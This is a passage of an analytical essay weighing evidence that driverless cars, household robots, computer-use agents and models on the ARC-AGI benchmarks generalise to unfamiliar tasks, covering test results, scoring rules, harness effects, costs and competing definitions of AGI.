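Alphabet's Waymo opened its driverless taxi service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing it to 14 cities, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). According to dpa-AFX's *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026), the fleet has more than 4,000 vehicles, and Tesla also offers driverless rides in several cities. Waymo had claimed more than 200 million autonomous miles by February, according to SVDaily's *Waymo Launches in Four New Cities* (2026).

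Nobody had a driverless record like this in 2019, but Waymo's cars carry passengers only inside areas that the company has chosen. In late October it added nearly 250 square miles across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). A person who can drive in Nashville can drive to the next town without anyone extending a boundary first.

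Engineers call this Level 4 driving, meaning the car drives itself under conditions its makers specify. Chollet's example was a Level 5 car, which could drive anywhere a person could, so Waymo's service isn't an attempt at his test.

Before opening in a new city, Waymo makes a detailed map of its lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights. The cars compare the map with what their sensors detect, so they can still respond when roadworks close a lane. But Waymo already knows a good deal about every junction before the service opens. By Chollet's developer-aware standard, the city is therefore less new to a Waymo car than to a person driving there for the first time.

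Remote workers also help the cars. In a confusing scene, a car can send them a question, such as whether a lane is closed. Waymo says the workers only give advice and the car still does the driving.

A power cut that put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco in December 2025 showed how much this advice can matter. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and said they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But some cars asked for confirmation first, and so many asked at once that replies were slow and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service.

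Waymo's cars mostly handled a single dark traffic light, which was a known unknown. The company evidently hadn't prepared for a whole district of dark lights and a queue of requests for human advice. Human drivers also had difficulty that evening, but they didn't have to ask for advice before crossing.

Researchers at Waymo reported in 2025 that in 56.7 million driverless miles, its cars had far fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had in the same places. That is good evidence of skill, but it doesn't show how well the cars would drive elsewhere. Chollet accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when the task itself is the goal. For example, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), anyone in San Antonio has been able to take a Waymo to the airport since 14 October, and a passenger making that trip doesn't need the car to be able to drive in Mumbai too.

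### Household robots

The American company Physical Intelligence tested robots in three real homes that were absent from their training data (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025, *π0.5*). The robots' tasks were to put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. The researchers measured the share of steps completed, so a robot that put away half the dishes scored about 50 per cent. The robots did these jobs fairly consistently, but they had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, their arms sometimes blocked their view of a spill, and they sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times.

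Black and colleagues also trained versions of the model on the same amount of data, drawn from between 3 and 104 locations, and tested them in mock homes. Performance generally improved with the number of locations, and the version with 104 did about as well as one trained in the test homes. Without data from other robots and from the web, even training in the test homes gave much worse results.

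A year later, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) reported in *π0.7* on a newer model from the same company. It followed sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that it had not trained in. They say the model often succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time at tasks from its training, and between 60 and 80 per cent of the time at new tasks or at familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot.

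The model folded shirts with a large pair of industrial arms, although the researchers had never collected laundry data with them. It succeeded 80 per cent of the time. Ten experienced operators, who controlled the same arms remotely and had never used them to fold a shirt, succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time. On this task, the model transferred a skill to unfamiliar arms about as well as the operators did.

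The robot needed more help with longer jobs. It could not reliably cook a sweet potato in an air fryer unless a person gave it instructions one at a time, such as "open the air fryer". Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) gives success rates of 5 per cent without instructions and 95 per cent with them. The researchers could then use the coaching sessions to train a model to give the instructions in place of a person. People often learn from a teacher in much the same way, but Chollet's definition of broad generalisation requires a system to manage without further human help.

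In September 2026 the American company Figure ran a stricter test, in which its humanoid robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. The robots succeeded in 56 per cent of trials, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. An otherwise comparable model that had not trained on Figure's data on human behaviour succeeded in 9 per cent.

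Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* adds that Figure used one fixed version of the system for each task and claims that nobody intervened directly. These results are the company's own, and outside scientists haven't reviewed them. The homes were new to the robots, but Figure had trained them on the same three chores elsewhere, and those chores are a small part of what people do around the house.

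None of these results amounts to passing the coffee test. Physical Intelligence's newer model can operate an espresso machine, but its training included making espresso, and a stranger's coffee maker may be quite different.

Robotics companies still plan for human help. Buyers of 1X's NEO, a home robot, can schedule a remote expert to supervise it during unfamiliar or complicated tasks, Market Business News reports. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) invites businesses to upload data from their own robots and use it to train the company's model further for each application. This training may be a sensible way to make a product reliable, but in Chollet's terms it is added preparation for a task the makers know about.

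### Computer-use agents

Computer-use agents are AI models that operate ordinary software by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) tested them on 108 jobs that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours.

One job is to file an expenses claim. The agent has to read the company's guidelines, find receipts in emails and bank records, look up the employee's details in an old report and enter everything in an awkward web portal. Partway through, a new email arrives that changes what the claim should contain. Some of the evidence is inconsistent, so the agent should ask the user about it before submitting the form.

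The researchers scored each job in two ways. Full completion means that the agent met every requirement. The partial score gives credit for each requirement met, and there were about 27 of these per job on average. The best completion rates for five of the models were as follows:

| Model | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
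| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% |

The choice of score can change the ranking. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned slightly more partial credit than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 but completed fewer jobs. The jobs that Claude Opus 4.8 completed account for 20.6 points of its partial credit, so it must have averaged about 43 per cent on the rest. It usually made real progress, but partly correct work, such as an expenses claim that is 43 per cent right, may be useless.

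The same model scored 83.5 per cent on a version of the original OSWorld, where a typical job takes a person about two minutes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) likewise describes AndroidWorld, a test of phone use, as saturated for specialised agents on simple jobs in a single app.

Length explains part of the difference. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 per cent of the jobs that take people less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. But they did poorly on even the shorter jobs. Yuan and colleagues found that the agents could generally use the software. They failed because they forgot requirements, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check their work.

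No person intervened during these tests. Another AI model played the user and answered questions only if the agent asked. Yuan and colleagues built the tasks specially, so the agents' developers are unlikely to have prepared for those particular ones, though they certainly knew people would use the agents for office work. The tasks also varied widely, and included video editing and 3D design.

Only ten of the 108 jobs changed while the agent was working. On these, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 earned partial scores of about 45 or 46 per cent, not far below their averages for all the jobs. Such changes were therefore probably not the agents' main problem, although an agent that failed to respond to one could still earn a partial score from the other steps, which may carry most of the credit.

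These results date from June 2026, and developers release new models every few months, so the best score may well be higher by now. Later scores won't always be comparable. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), for instance, uses a different harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and is allowed to do. This harness lets the model run commands directly as well as click and type, whereas the main agents in the official results typically work only through the screen. Yuan and colleagues have also published their 108 jobs, so developers can now practise on them.

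### Telling flexibility from coverage

Practice of this kind is a problem for every test of broad generalisation. Suppose robot A has practised 95 per cent of the situations that come up in ordinary homes, and it handles all of these but fails in every other situation. Robot B handles the 60 per cent it has practised and can work out what to do in 87.5 per cent of the rest. Both robots succeed 95 per cent of the time in an ordinary home, but in situations that neither has practised, A always fails and B succeeds 87.5 per cent of the time.

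Robot B is flexible, while robot A has only dense coverage, meaning its training included something close to almost everything it will meet. An ordinary test can't distinguish the two, and the test becomes even less informative as A's makers add to A's training.

A large fleet of cars can gather many examples of very rare events. If a hazard turns up once in every 10 million miles, Waymo's cars would have met it about 20 times in 200 million miles, and its engineers could have prepared them for the next time. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year for 50 years has about a 5 per cent chance of meeting it, and would then have to work out a response on the spot. A person may therefore need flexibility to handle a hazard that a fleet can handle using records of earlier encounters.

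Testing robots in homes left out of their training data is a partial solution, because a robot can't succeed there by remembering where the drawers are. However, Figure tested its robots only in the San Francisco Bay Area, where homes have a lot in common, and data from 104 locations may cover most of the ways kitchens differ. Black and colleagues' model did as well as one trained in the test homes, but either flexibility or thorough training could explain that result. Homes that differ from the training homes in some important way would make a more revealing test. For example, a robot that has only made Western beds could be asked to put away a futon.

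Researchers can also change the rules, so that copying the training data gives the wrong result. In Ai and colleagues' training data, robots clearing a table put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When told to do the reverse, the researchers' new model did much better than the company's earlier models. It could also move food from a microwave to a fridge, although the researchers had collected data only for the opposite direction. For this task it depended on a second model, trained partly on web images, that generated pictures of what the scene should look like next.

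These tests are good evidence that the model doesn't just repeat what usually happens in its training data. But the instructions specified exactly what to do, and its training may have covered every movement it needed. The model didn't have to discover that the rules had changed.

A more specific objection to the air-fryer demonstration is that the training data included a similar task. Physical Intelligence said that it found only two episodes in its training data of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some clips from DROID, an open collection of robot data. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that in the DROID footage, a robot arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside. That is very similar to putting in a sweet potato. The company describes these clips as "quite different" from what its own robot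 did, and argues that this kind of generalisation consists of combining familiar skills in new ways.

Ai and colleagues concede that with so much training data, they can't establish which tasks are truly new to the model. They add that this matters little in practice, because the user can get a new job done without collecting more data either way. This is true when the robot succeeds. But whether a task is truly new matters for predicting failures, because a robot that relies on close matches in its training data will fail when there isn't one.

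They also found that removing the most varied fifth of their robot data hurt performance on new tasks far more than removing a random fifth. This shows that variety matters, but not whether it helps by improving coverage or by making the model more flexible. To find out, the researchers could remove every clip of an air fryer or a similar drawer, retrain the model and coach it through cooking the same sweet potato. If it succeeded about as often as before, the bottle in the DROID footage would no longer plausibly explain its success.

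## How machines do on tasks they were not prepared for

It would be very hard to find and remove everything that resembles an air fryer from a robot's training data. Chollet took a different approach with ARC, whose designers invent new tasks and keep the ones used for scoring secret. They have released three versions since 2019. Language models at first scored close to zero on each version and have since passed 90 per cent on all three, although on the newest version that depends on the harness.

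### An ARC puzzle

Each puzzle in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out what change turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The grids are at most 30 by 30 squares and use ten colours.

In one puzzle, each example is a pair of grids. In the first grid, green squares on a black background form loops and stray lines. The second grid is the same, except that the black squares inside the loops are yellow. The examples show that a loop counts as closed even if its green squares touch only at the corners. The solver then colours in a new grid, and a single wrong square makes the answer wrong.

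The puzzles require no language or schooling, only a few ideas from core knowledge, such as the difference between inside and outside. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers are useless, and a handful of examples is far too few for the kind of training that teaches a program to recognise cats.

A solver that had never seen anything like these puzzles would need extreme generalisation to do well. But the puzzles all share one format, so developers who know it can prepare a system for coloured grids in general, much as a carmaker can prepare a self-driving car for the road. If such a system does well, its generalisation is closer to broad than extreme.

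### The first two versions

A typical ARC-AGI-1 puzzle takes a person about 30 seconds, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper introducing the third version. But people often get the puzzles wrong. In LeGris (2024), people recruited online solved an average of 76.2 per cent of the public training puzzles and 64.2 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles. For 790 of the 800 puzzles, at least one person found the answer within three attempts.

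Machines did much worse for years. In a 2020 competition, the winning program solved about 20 per cent of the secret puzzles by trying out combinations of hand-written operations. Language models went from 0 per cent with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5 per cent with GPT-4o in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7 per cent in December 2024, and 87.5 per cent with far more computing power. It was one of the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and OpenAI had also trained it on the public training puzzles.

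ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It still uses grids, but a rule may now have several steps or depend on symbols whose meaning the solver has to work out. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports that in May 2025 o3 solved 3 per cent of these puzzles, while the average person solved 60 per cent. Fourteen months later another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 92.5 per cent.

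The human figure is less certain than it looks. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that ARC Prize's own technical paper gives an average of 75 per cent, apparently because it includes many easier puzzles from the public training set. The choice of average affects when machines can be said to have overtaken people. A system described in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) scored 72.9 per cent, between the two human averages.

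### Search and practice

That system relied on heavy search. It made 14,106 attempts to call the model GPT-5.2 on the public puzzles, but rate limits, time-outs and server errors caused all but 2,216 to fail. Each secret puzzle cost $38.99. GPT-5.2 Pro, the best single model on the leaderboard at the time, scored 54.2 per cent at $15.72 per puzzle, so the search and the choice among answers added nearly 19 points.

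People also consider several rules before they settle on one, but not thousands. Whether the machine's longer search counts against it depends on the measure. In Chollet's formula, a long search adds nothing to priors or experience, so it does not lower a system's score. The search becomes a problem when developers have supplied the list of rules, as they did in 2020, because the system then starts with much of the solution.

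Practice on similar puzzles is harder to detect. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple way to prepare a model for the test. Developers have a model write new puzzles in the same format and solve them. They keep the solutions that a checking program confirms, train the model on the reasoning behind them, and repeat the process, possibly for millions of puzzles. A secret puzzle may then differ very little from one the model has practised.

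ARC Prize thinks something like this has happened, intentionally or not. Its evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received the puzzles as grids of numbers. The prompt didn't mention ARC or explain which number stood for which colour, but in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC does.

This is good evidence that the model's training included ARC material. It is much weaker evidence that practice explains the score, because knowing that 3 means green doesn't reveal the rule of a new puzzle. People have discussed ARC online since 2019, so a model could learn the colour code from ordinary web pages.

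Teams in ARC Prize's annual competitions openly prepare their systems for the puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a winning score of 24.03 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The winning team, from Nvidia, generated its own practice puzzles and used test-time training, in which a system adjusts its model to each new puzzle before answering.

A year later, four teams passed 85 per cent. Yi-Chia Chen, working with the Austrian Fields Model Initiative, won with 91.25 per cent, using open-source AI and no internet connection, according to the initiative's own press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. The score is an impressive technical achievement but weak evidence of extreme generalisation, because the system's makers built it for this competition and knew what kind of task was coming.

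### Games without instructions

ARC Prize changed the format completely in March 2026 with ARC-AGI-3, which consists of 135 small games on a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. A machine is told only that it is playing a game and should try to win, not what the rules or the goal are. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions are no advantage.

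One of the games, tu93, resembles a maze. The player has to find a way through it, work out how to deal with guards, and allow for moving patrols. Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that random moves sometimes complete it, and later levels combine things the player has already learned.

ARC Prize tried to make preparation difficult. It published only 25 of the games, and it designed the 110 secret ones to be harder and to have mostly different rules. The games contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". The designers also checked for pairs of games that were too similar, meaning that one program could solve both and was less than half the combined length of two separate solutions. Hernández-Orallo's remark that Chollet's formalism has no practical role in ARC is therefore a little less true of this version, which uses program length as a rough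 measure of novelty.

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco on 414 candidate games. About ten people tried each game, and each person had a single attempt of roughly 20 minutes. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people finished every level, which is what it means by saying that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games.

An individual does much less well. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, and 145 of them (42 per cent) reached the end. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did. With more time, some of the others might have finished too.

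ARC-AGI-3, like an ordinary intelligence test, also can't reveal a boundary on human intelligence, because ARC Prize would have revised or thrown out any simple game that people were unable to learn.

### Counting actions

A machine's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions it takes as well as on how far it gets. For each level that it completes,

level score = (human actions / machine actions)²

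up to a maximum of 115 per cent. "Human actions" is the median for the first-time players who completed that level. If the median is 20 actions, a machine that takes 40 gets 25 per cent. One that takes 100 gets 4 per cent, and ARC Prize stops it there, at five times the human figure.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last five fifteenths. A machine that completes three levels at the human pace and then gets stuck therefore scores 40 per cent for the game. If it took twice as many actions on those levels, it would score 10 per cent.

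Only moves in the game count as actions. A machine can reason for hours between moves without penalty, but every button it presses to find out the rules adds to its count. The number of actions is therefore a fairly good stand-in for experience in Chollet's formula, though it doesn't measure priors.

momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, calls the scoring "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its statistics to get the result it wanted. Part of this complaint is fair. Players who gave up on a level have no effect on its baseline, so the standard comes only from those who succeeded, and squaring the ratio makes a slow machine look worse than it is.

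In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average tester would score 48 per cent. Few people would therefore reach 100 per cent, which represents completing everything at a typical pace. The commentator Alberto overstates human performance in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* when he says that humans reliably score above 90 per cent.

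ARC Prize at first used an even stricter baseline, the second-best player instead of the median. Under that baseline, the best model at launch, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37 per cent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. After ARC Prize switched to the median, the best launch score was 0.50 per cent, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. No reasonable baseline would have brought the models of March 2026 close to the average tester.

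### What the harness does

That gap closed within six months. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on ARC Prize's Standard harness in July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent later that month. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the same harness in September. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on a second harness, the Provider Adapter.

The two harnesses differ mainly in what information they keep available to the model. A reasoning model produces private reasoning before each move, and OpenAI noticed that the official harness discarded this reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again before each move. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

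OpenAI ran the same model with two settings from its own products. One kept the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared this score with Opus 5's 30.2 per cent, but the comparison isn't fair because the public games are easier than the secret ones.

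The Provider Adapter gives Astra the same two kinds of help. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists its scores on the secret games, and the total cost of each run, at different settings for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
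| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* observes, Astra did 34 points better with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with the most reasoning in the Standard harness. A model that can't remember what it has worked out gains less from extra thought. (It is odd that no reasoning beat a little reasoning in the Standard harness, and ARC Prize offers no explanation.)

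Chollet accepts settings that any customer can use and that nobody developed for ARC-AGI-3. He rules out harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format. This rule seems right, because a person who plays these games remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, so a machine that can do the same has no unfair advantage. The higher figure is therefore the better guide to what Astra can do, while the lower one is the right figure to compare with earlier models. TNW admits that its own coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, although the two scores came from different harnesses.

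A harness can also supply ideas about how to play. Researchers at Duke University built one after seeing three of the public games. It let a model run code to search its record of past moves and pick out what mattered. ARC Prize then tried it on public games that the researchers had not seen. In a version of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 without the harness and 97.1 per cent with it. In bp35, it scored 0 either way.

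*ARC-AGI-3* concludes from this that progress on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. But tr87 was not among the three games the Duke team had worked from, so the harness did help with at least one new game. The result shows that the help was patchy. People also find bp35 much harder than tr87. Half of the 12 who tried tr87 finished it, compared with one in seven for bp35.

### Adaptation, practice or search

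Astra's near-perfect score could come from real adaptation to each new game, from practice on similar games, or from a great deal of search.

Astra could not have relied on trial and error inside the games, because with the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning it took fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels, and on average about half as many. Earlier programs did depend on trial and error. The winner of a preview competition in 2025, a small network that learned which actions would change the picture, scored 12.58 per cent on three secret games. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing many more actions than people even after they could finish the games, but says it was wrong about the leading models. These models tend either to fail to work out how a game works or to play it about as efficiently as a person.

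Search inside the machine uses no actions in the game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes an agent called SARBLOH, which writes its own search programs and then carries out the whole sequence of moves they find. In one run it completed 143 of the 183 levels in the public games, and on those levels its median number of actions was 0.77 times the human baseline. It did not complete the other 40, and the study attributes such failures more to perception than to planning. *ARC-AGI-3* had argued that perception was not the obstacle, since the Duke harness could raise a score from 0 to 97 per cent. But that harness let the model process the grids with code, which may have given it the help with perception that it needed.

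Planning by search still requires a correct idea of the rules, which nobody gives the machine. In tu93, when ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, it first wrote a program to find routes through the maze. It then added one to deal with the guards, another for the patrols, and a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. People learn unfamiliar games in much the same way, but the human testers didn't have the help of code and played without even a notepad. The results from the Provider Adapter didn't depend on this set-up.

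Practice on similar games remains the hardest explanation to assess. ARC Prize released the first three games in July 2025, so the developers of Opus 5 and Astra had time to create thousands like them. The secret games differ from the public ones, but developers could have made their practice games varied too.

An independent test gives some support to this suspicion. On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as two rival models, and its lead over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way.

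A player who can state a new game's rules before the first move must be drawing on experience of similar games. People do this too, and anyone who has played a few video games would guess that they control the small figure next to a maze. But stating the rules so early suggests that some of the improvement on ARC-AGI-3 came from better priors for puzzle games, which the score does not take into account. Ning's collection can't show what Anthropic trained on, and one weak result on one puzzle is limited evidence.

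On balance, Astra seems to adapt. It worked out rules that neither it nor, as far as anyone knows, its makers had met, and it needed less experience than people did. This is better evidence of broad generalisation than any robot or driverless car has given, because the games had different rules and goals, and nobody explained them. It is less convincing as evidence of extreme generalisation, because all the secret games are turn-based puzzles on a coloured grid, and OpenAI knew that such games were coming. ARC Prize stresses that the format is narrow, with fixed rules and definite goals, and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

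### What it costs

Astra's best run on the 55 secret games used for these scores cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers around $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. If people finish 42 per cent of games, as they did in the public set, that comes to about $35 per finished game. Astra finished nearly every game, so its cost per finished game was roughly ten times that of a person.

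ARC Prize also estimates that a human brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game. That estimate covers only energy, while the price of using Astra also has to cover computers, staff and profit. Wages are therefore the fairer comparison with Astra's price for anyone deciding whether to use the model or hire a person. Neither figure includes the cost of training the model or raising the person.

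### Other unfamiliar games

Commercial games can test models independently of benchmark designers. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol has finished *Pokémon FireRed* and *Slay the Spire*. Both games are old and popular, and there is plenty of advice about them online, so these successes are poor evidence of how the model would do on new tasks.

Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, came closer to a real test by having the model play a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training data ended. The model won. It could not have read a guide to the sequel, but it could have read many guides to the original, in which the player also builds a deck of cards and uses it to fight monsters. Winning one randomised challenge shows that the model can apply its knowledge of one game to a closely related one, which is near transfer.

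By this standard, the ARC-AGI-3 games are stranger than any commercial game, because commercial designers want players to recognise what they see. A more demanding test would secretly change the format as well as the rules. Developers who had prepared for coloured grids might then face a game played through sound, or a negotiation with several other players. ARC Prize says it is considering how its next tests could measure open-ended innovation and AI systems' ability to improve themselves, but it has not announced their format.

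### New problems in familiar fields

Researchers can also choose problems that nobody has solved, so that a machine's makers can't have known the answers. Epoch AI, a research institute, uses a set of 68 open problems associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved two of them in a run with a fixed budget.

Comparing two out of 68 with 99.9 per cent means little, because mathematicians had solved none of these problems, whereas at least two untrained people had finished every ARC-AGI-3 game. The two solutions are evidence of great depth in a field where the model had been trained on the same kind of task. Mathematics has an enormous literature, and computers can often check proofs line by line, so developers can give a model a great deal of reliably marked practice.

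*ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models do well only where they have this combination of broad knowledge and exact feedback, whereas human reasoning "is *not* bound by domain knowledge". The claim about humans goes too far, because the Wason selection task showed that familiar content makes an enormous difference to people as well, even if they need less of it than machines do.

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 came months after the paper and count against the first half of its claim, at least if OpenAI did not train the model on very many similar games. But the claim has held up better on tasks without exact feedback. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers on machine learning. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A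 further run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, ended much the same way.

There were only two cases, and the judges already had their own answers. Still, the agents struggled in a field they knew far more about than any ARC player knows about a new game. An ARC-AGI-3 player knows a level is complete when the next one begins, but a researcher gets no such signal and has to judge whether a result answers the question. That judgment may be harder for these systems than learning unfamiliar rules.

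## What follows for claims that machines are approaching general intelligence

A model may learn an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a person and still be unable to judge whether its own research answers a question. Whether such a model is close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) depends largely on what the speaker means by the term. Some people use it for a machine that matches humans across many tasks, ARC Prize for one that learns as efficiently as humans do, and others for one that could learn anything.

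The last claim is the least informative. Any computer with enough memory can run every program, but no learner can learn every computable sequence, so the claim is trivially true if it is about running programs and false if it is about learning. The other two claims are worth testing, and a machine could pass one test and fail the other.

### Matching an educated adult

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, test each with tasks adapted from those psychologists give to people, and award up to 10 points for each:

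| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4 overall but made no gain in storing memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 per cent overall and still be badly handicapped by a kind of amnesia.

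They add that developers can disguise this weakness by giving a model a very long record to work from. The summaries that helped GPT-6 Astra in ARC-AGI-3 do something similar. They help a model finish a game, but unless somebody saves them and supplies them again, the model has to learn the same game from scratch the next time it plays.

The total also depends on the weights. If storing memories were worth 30 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70 equally, GPT-5's score would fall to about 44 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable and recommend reporting the whole profile as well as the total.

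This definition is broad, but it mostly measures what a system can already do, so a developer could gain many of the points through more training. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording questions to catch models that have practised the test, but a reworded question is only slightly new.

In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed GPT-5's score of 57 per cent, which is little evidence of how newer models would score. Lists of failures go out of date too. Todd argues in *Do we already have AGI?* that leading models are limited because they can't finish a children's Pokémon game, but OpenAI now says that GPT-5.6 Sol has finished one.

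### The argument in Nature

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in the journal *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. They start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, according to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

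They break this down into breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. They then remove requirements that no individual human meets, such as being free from error or able to do every task. They also don't require a machine to work like a brain or surpass people.

Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes how they sort the evidence into three levels:

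- ordinary conversation and basic literacy, as in a Turing test, where a judge tries to tell a machine from a person;
- expert work, such as winning gold at academic olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields;
- revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make.

They think language models have reached the first two levels. Johnson mentions a separate 2025 experiment, also at the University of California, San Diego, in which judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they chose the real people.

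We usually credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than this, and without looking inside their heads. Chen and his colleagues argue that it would be unfair to demand more of a machine. They also think it is biased to require a body, since we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio.

The argument depends on people being generally intelligent. Chen and his colleagues acknowledge the view that nobody is, but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. In Chen's own summary, language models have general intelligence "insofar as individual humans possess" it. LeCun could agree with that sentence and still deny that either humans or language models have general intelligence.

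They also set aside learning efficiency, which Chollet puts at the centre of intelligence. In reply to the complaint that models need far more data than children, they compare two chess masters who now play equally well, although one took ten years to reach that level and the other took one. But anyone choosing one of them to learn an unfamiliar game in a few days would have good reason to prefer the faster learner.

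### Whether behaviour is enough

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects in a comment on Daily Nous that good answers don't prove intelligence. In principle, a gigantic table could list a suitable reply to every possible message. A machine that looked up its replies in this table would pass any typed test, but only the people who wrote the table would have shown intelligence.

In Chollet's terms, this lookup machine has great skill and no generalisation. Nobody could build one for ARC-AGI-3, though, because the benchmark's grid has about 10^4932 possible states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin replies to this kind of point that the example concerns the concept of intelligence, so size is irrelevant. He is right about the concept, but size still matters when test results are used as evidence of generalisation, because a machine that does well on enough new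 problems can't simply be looking up the answers.

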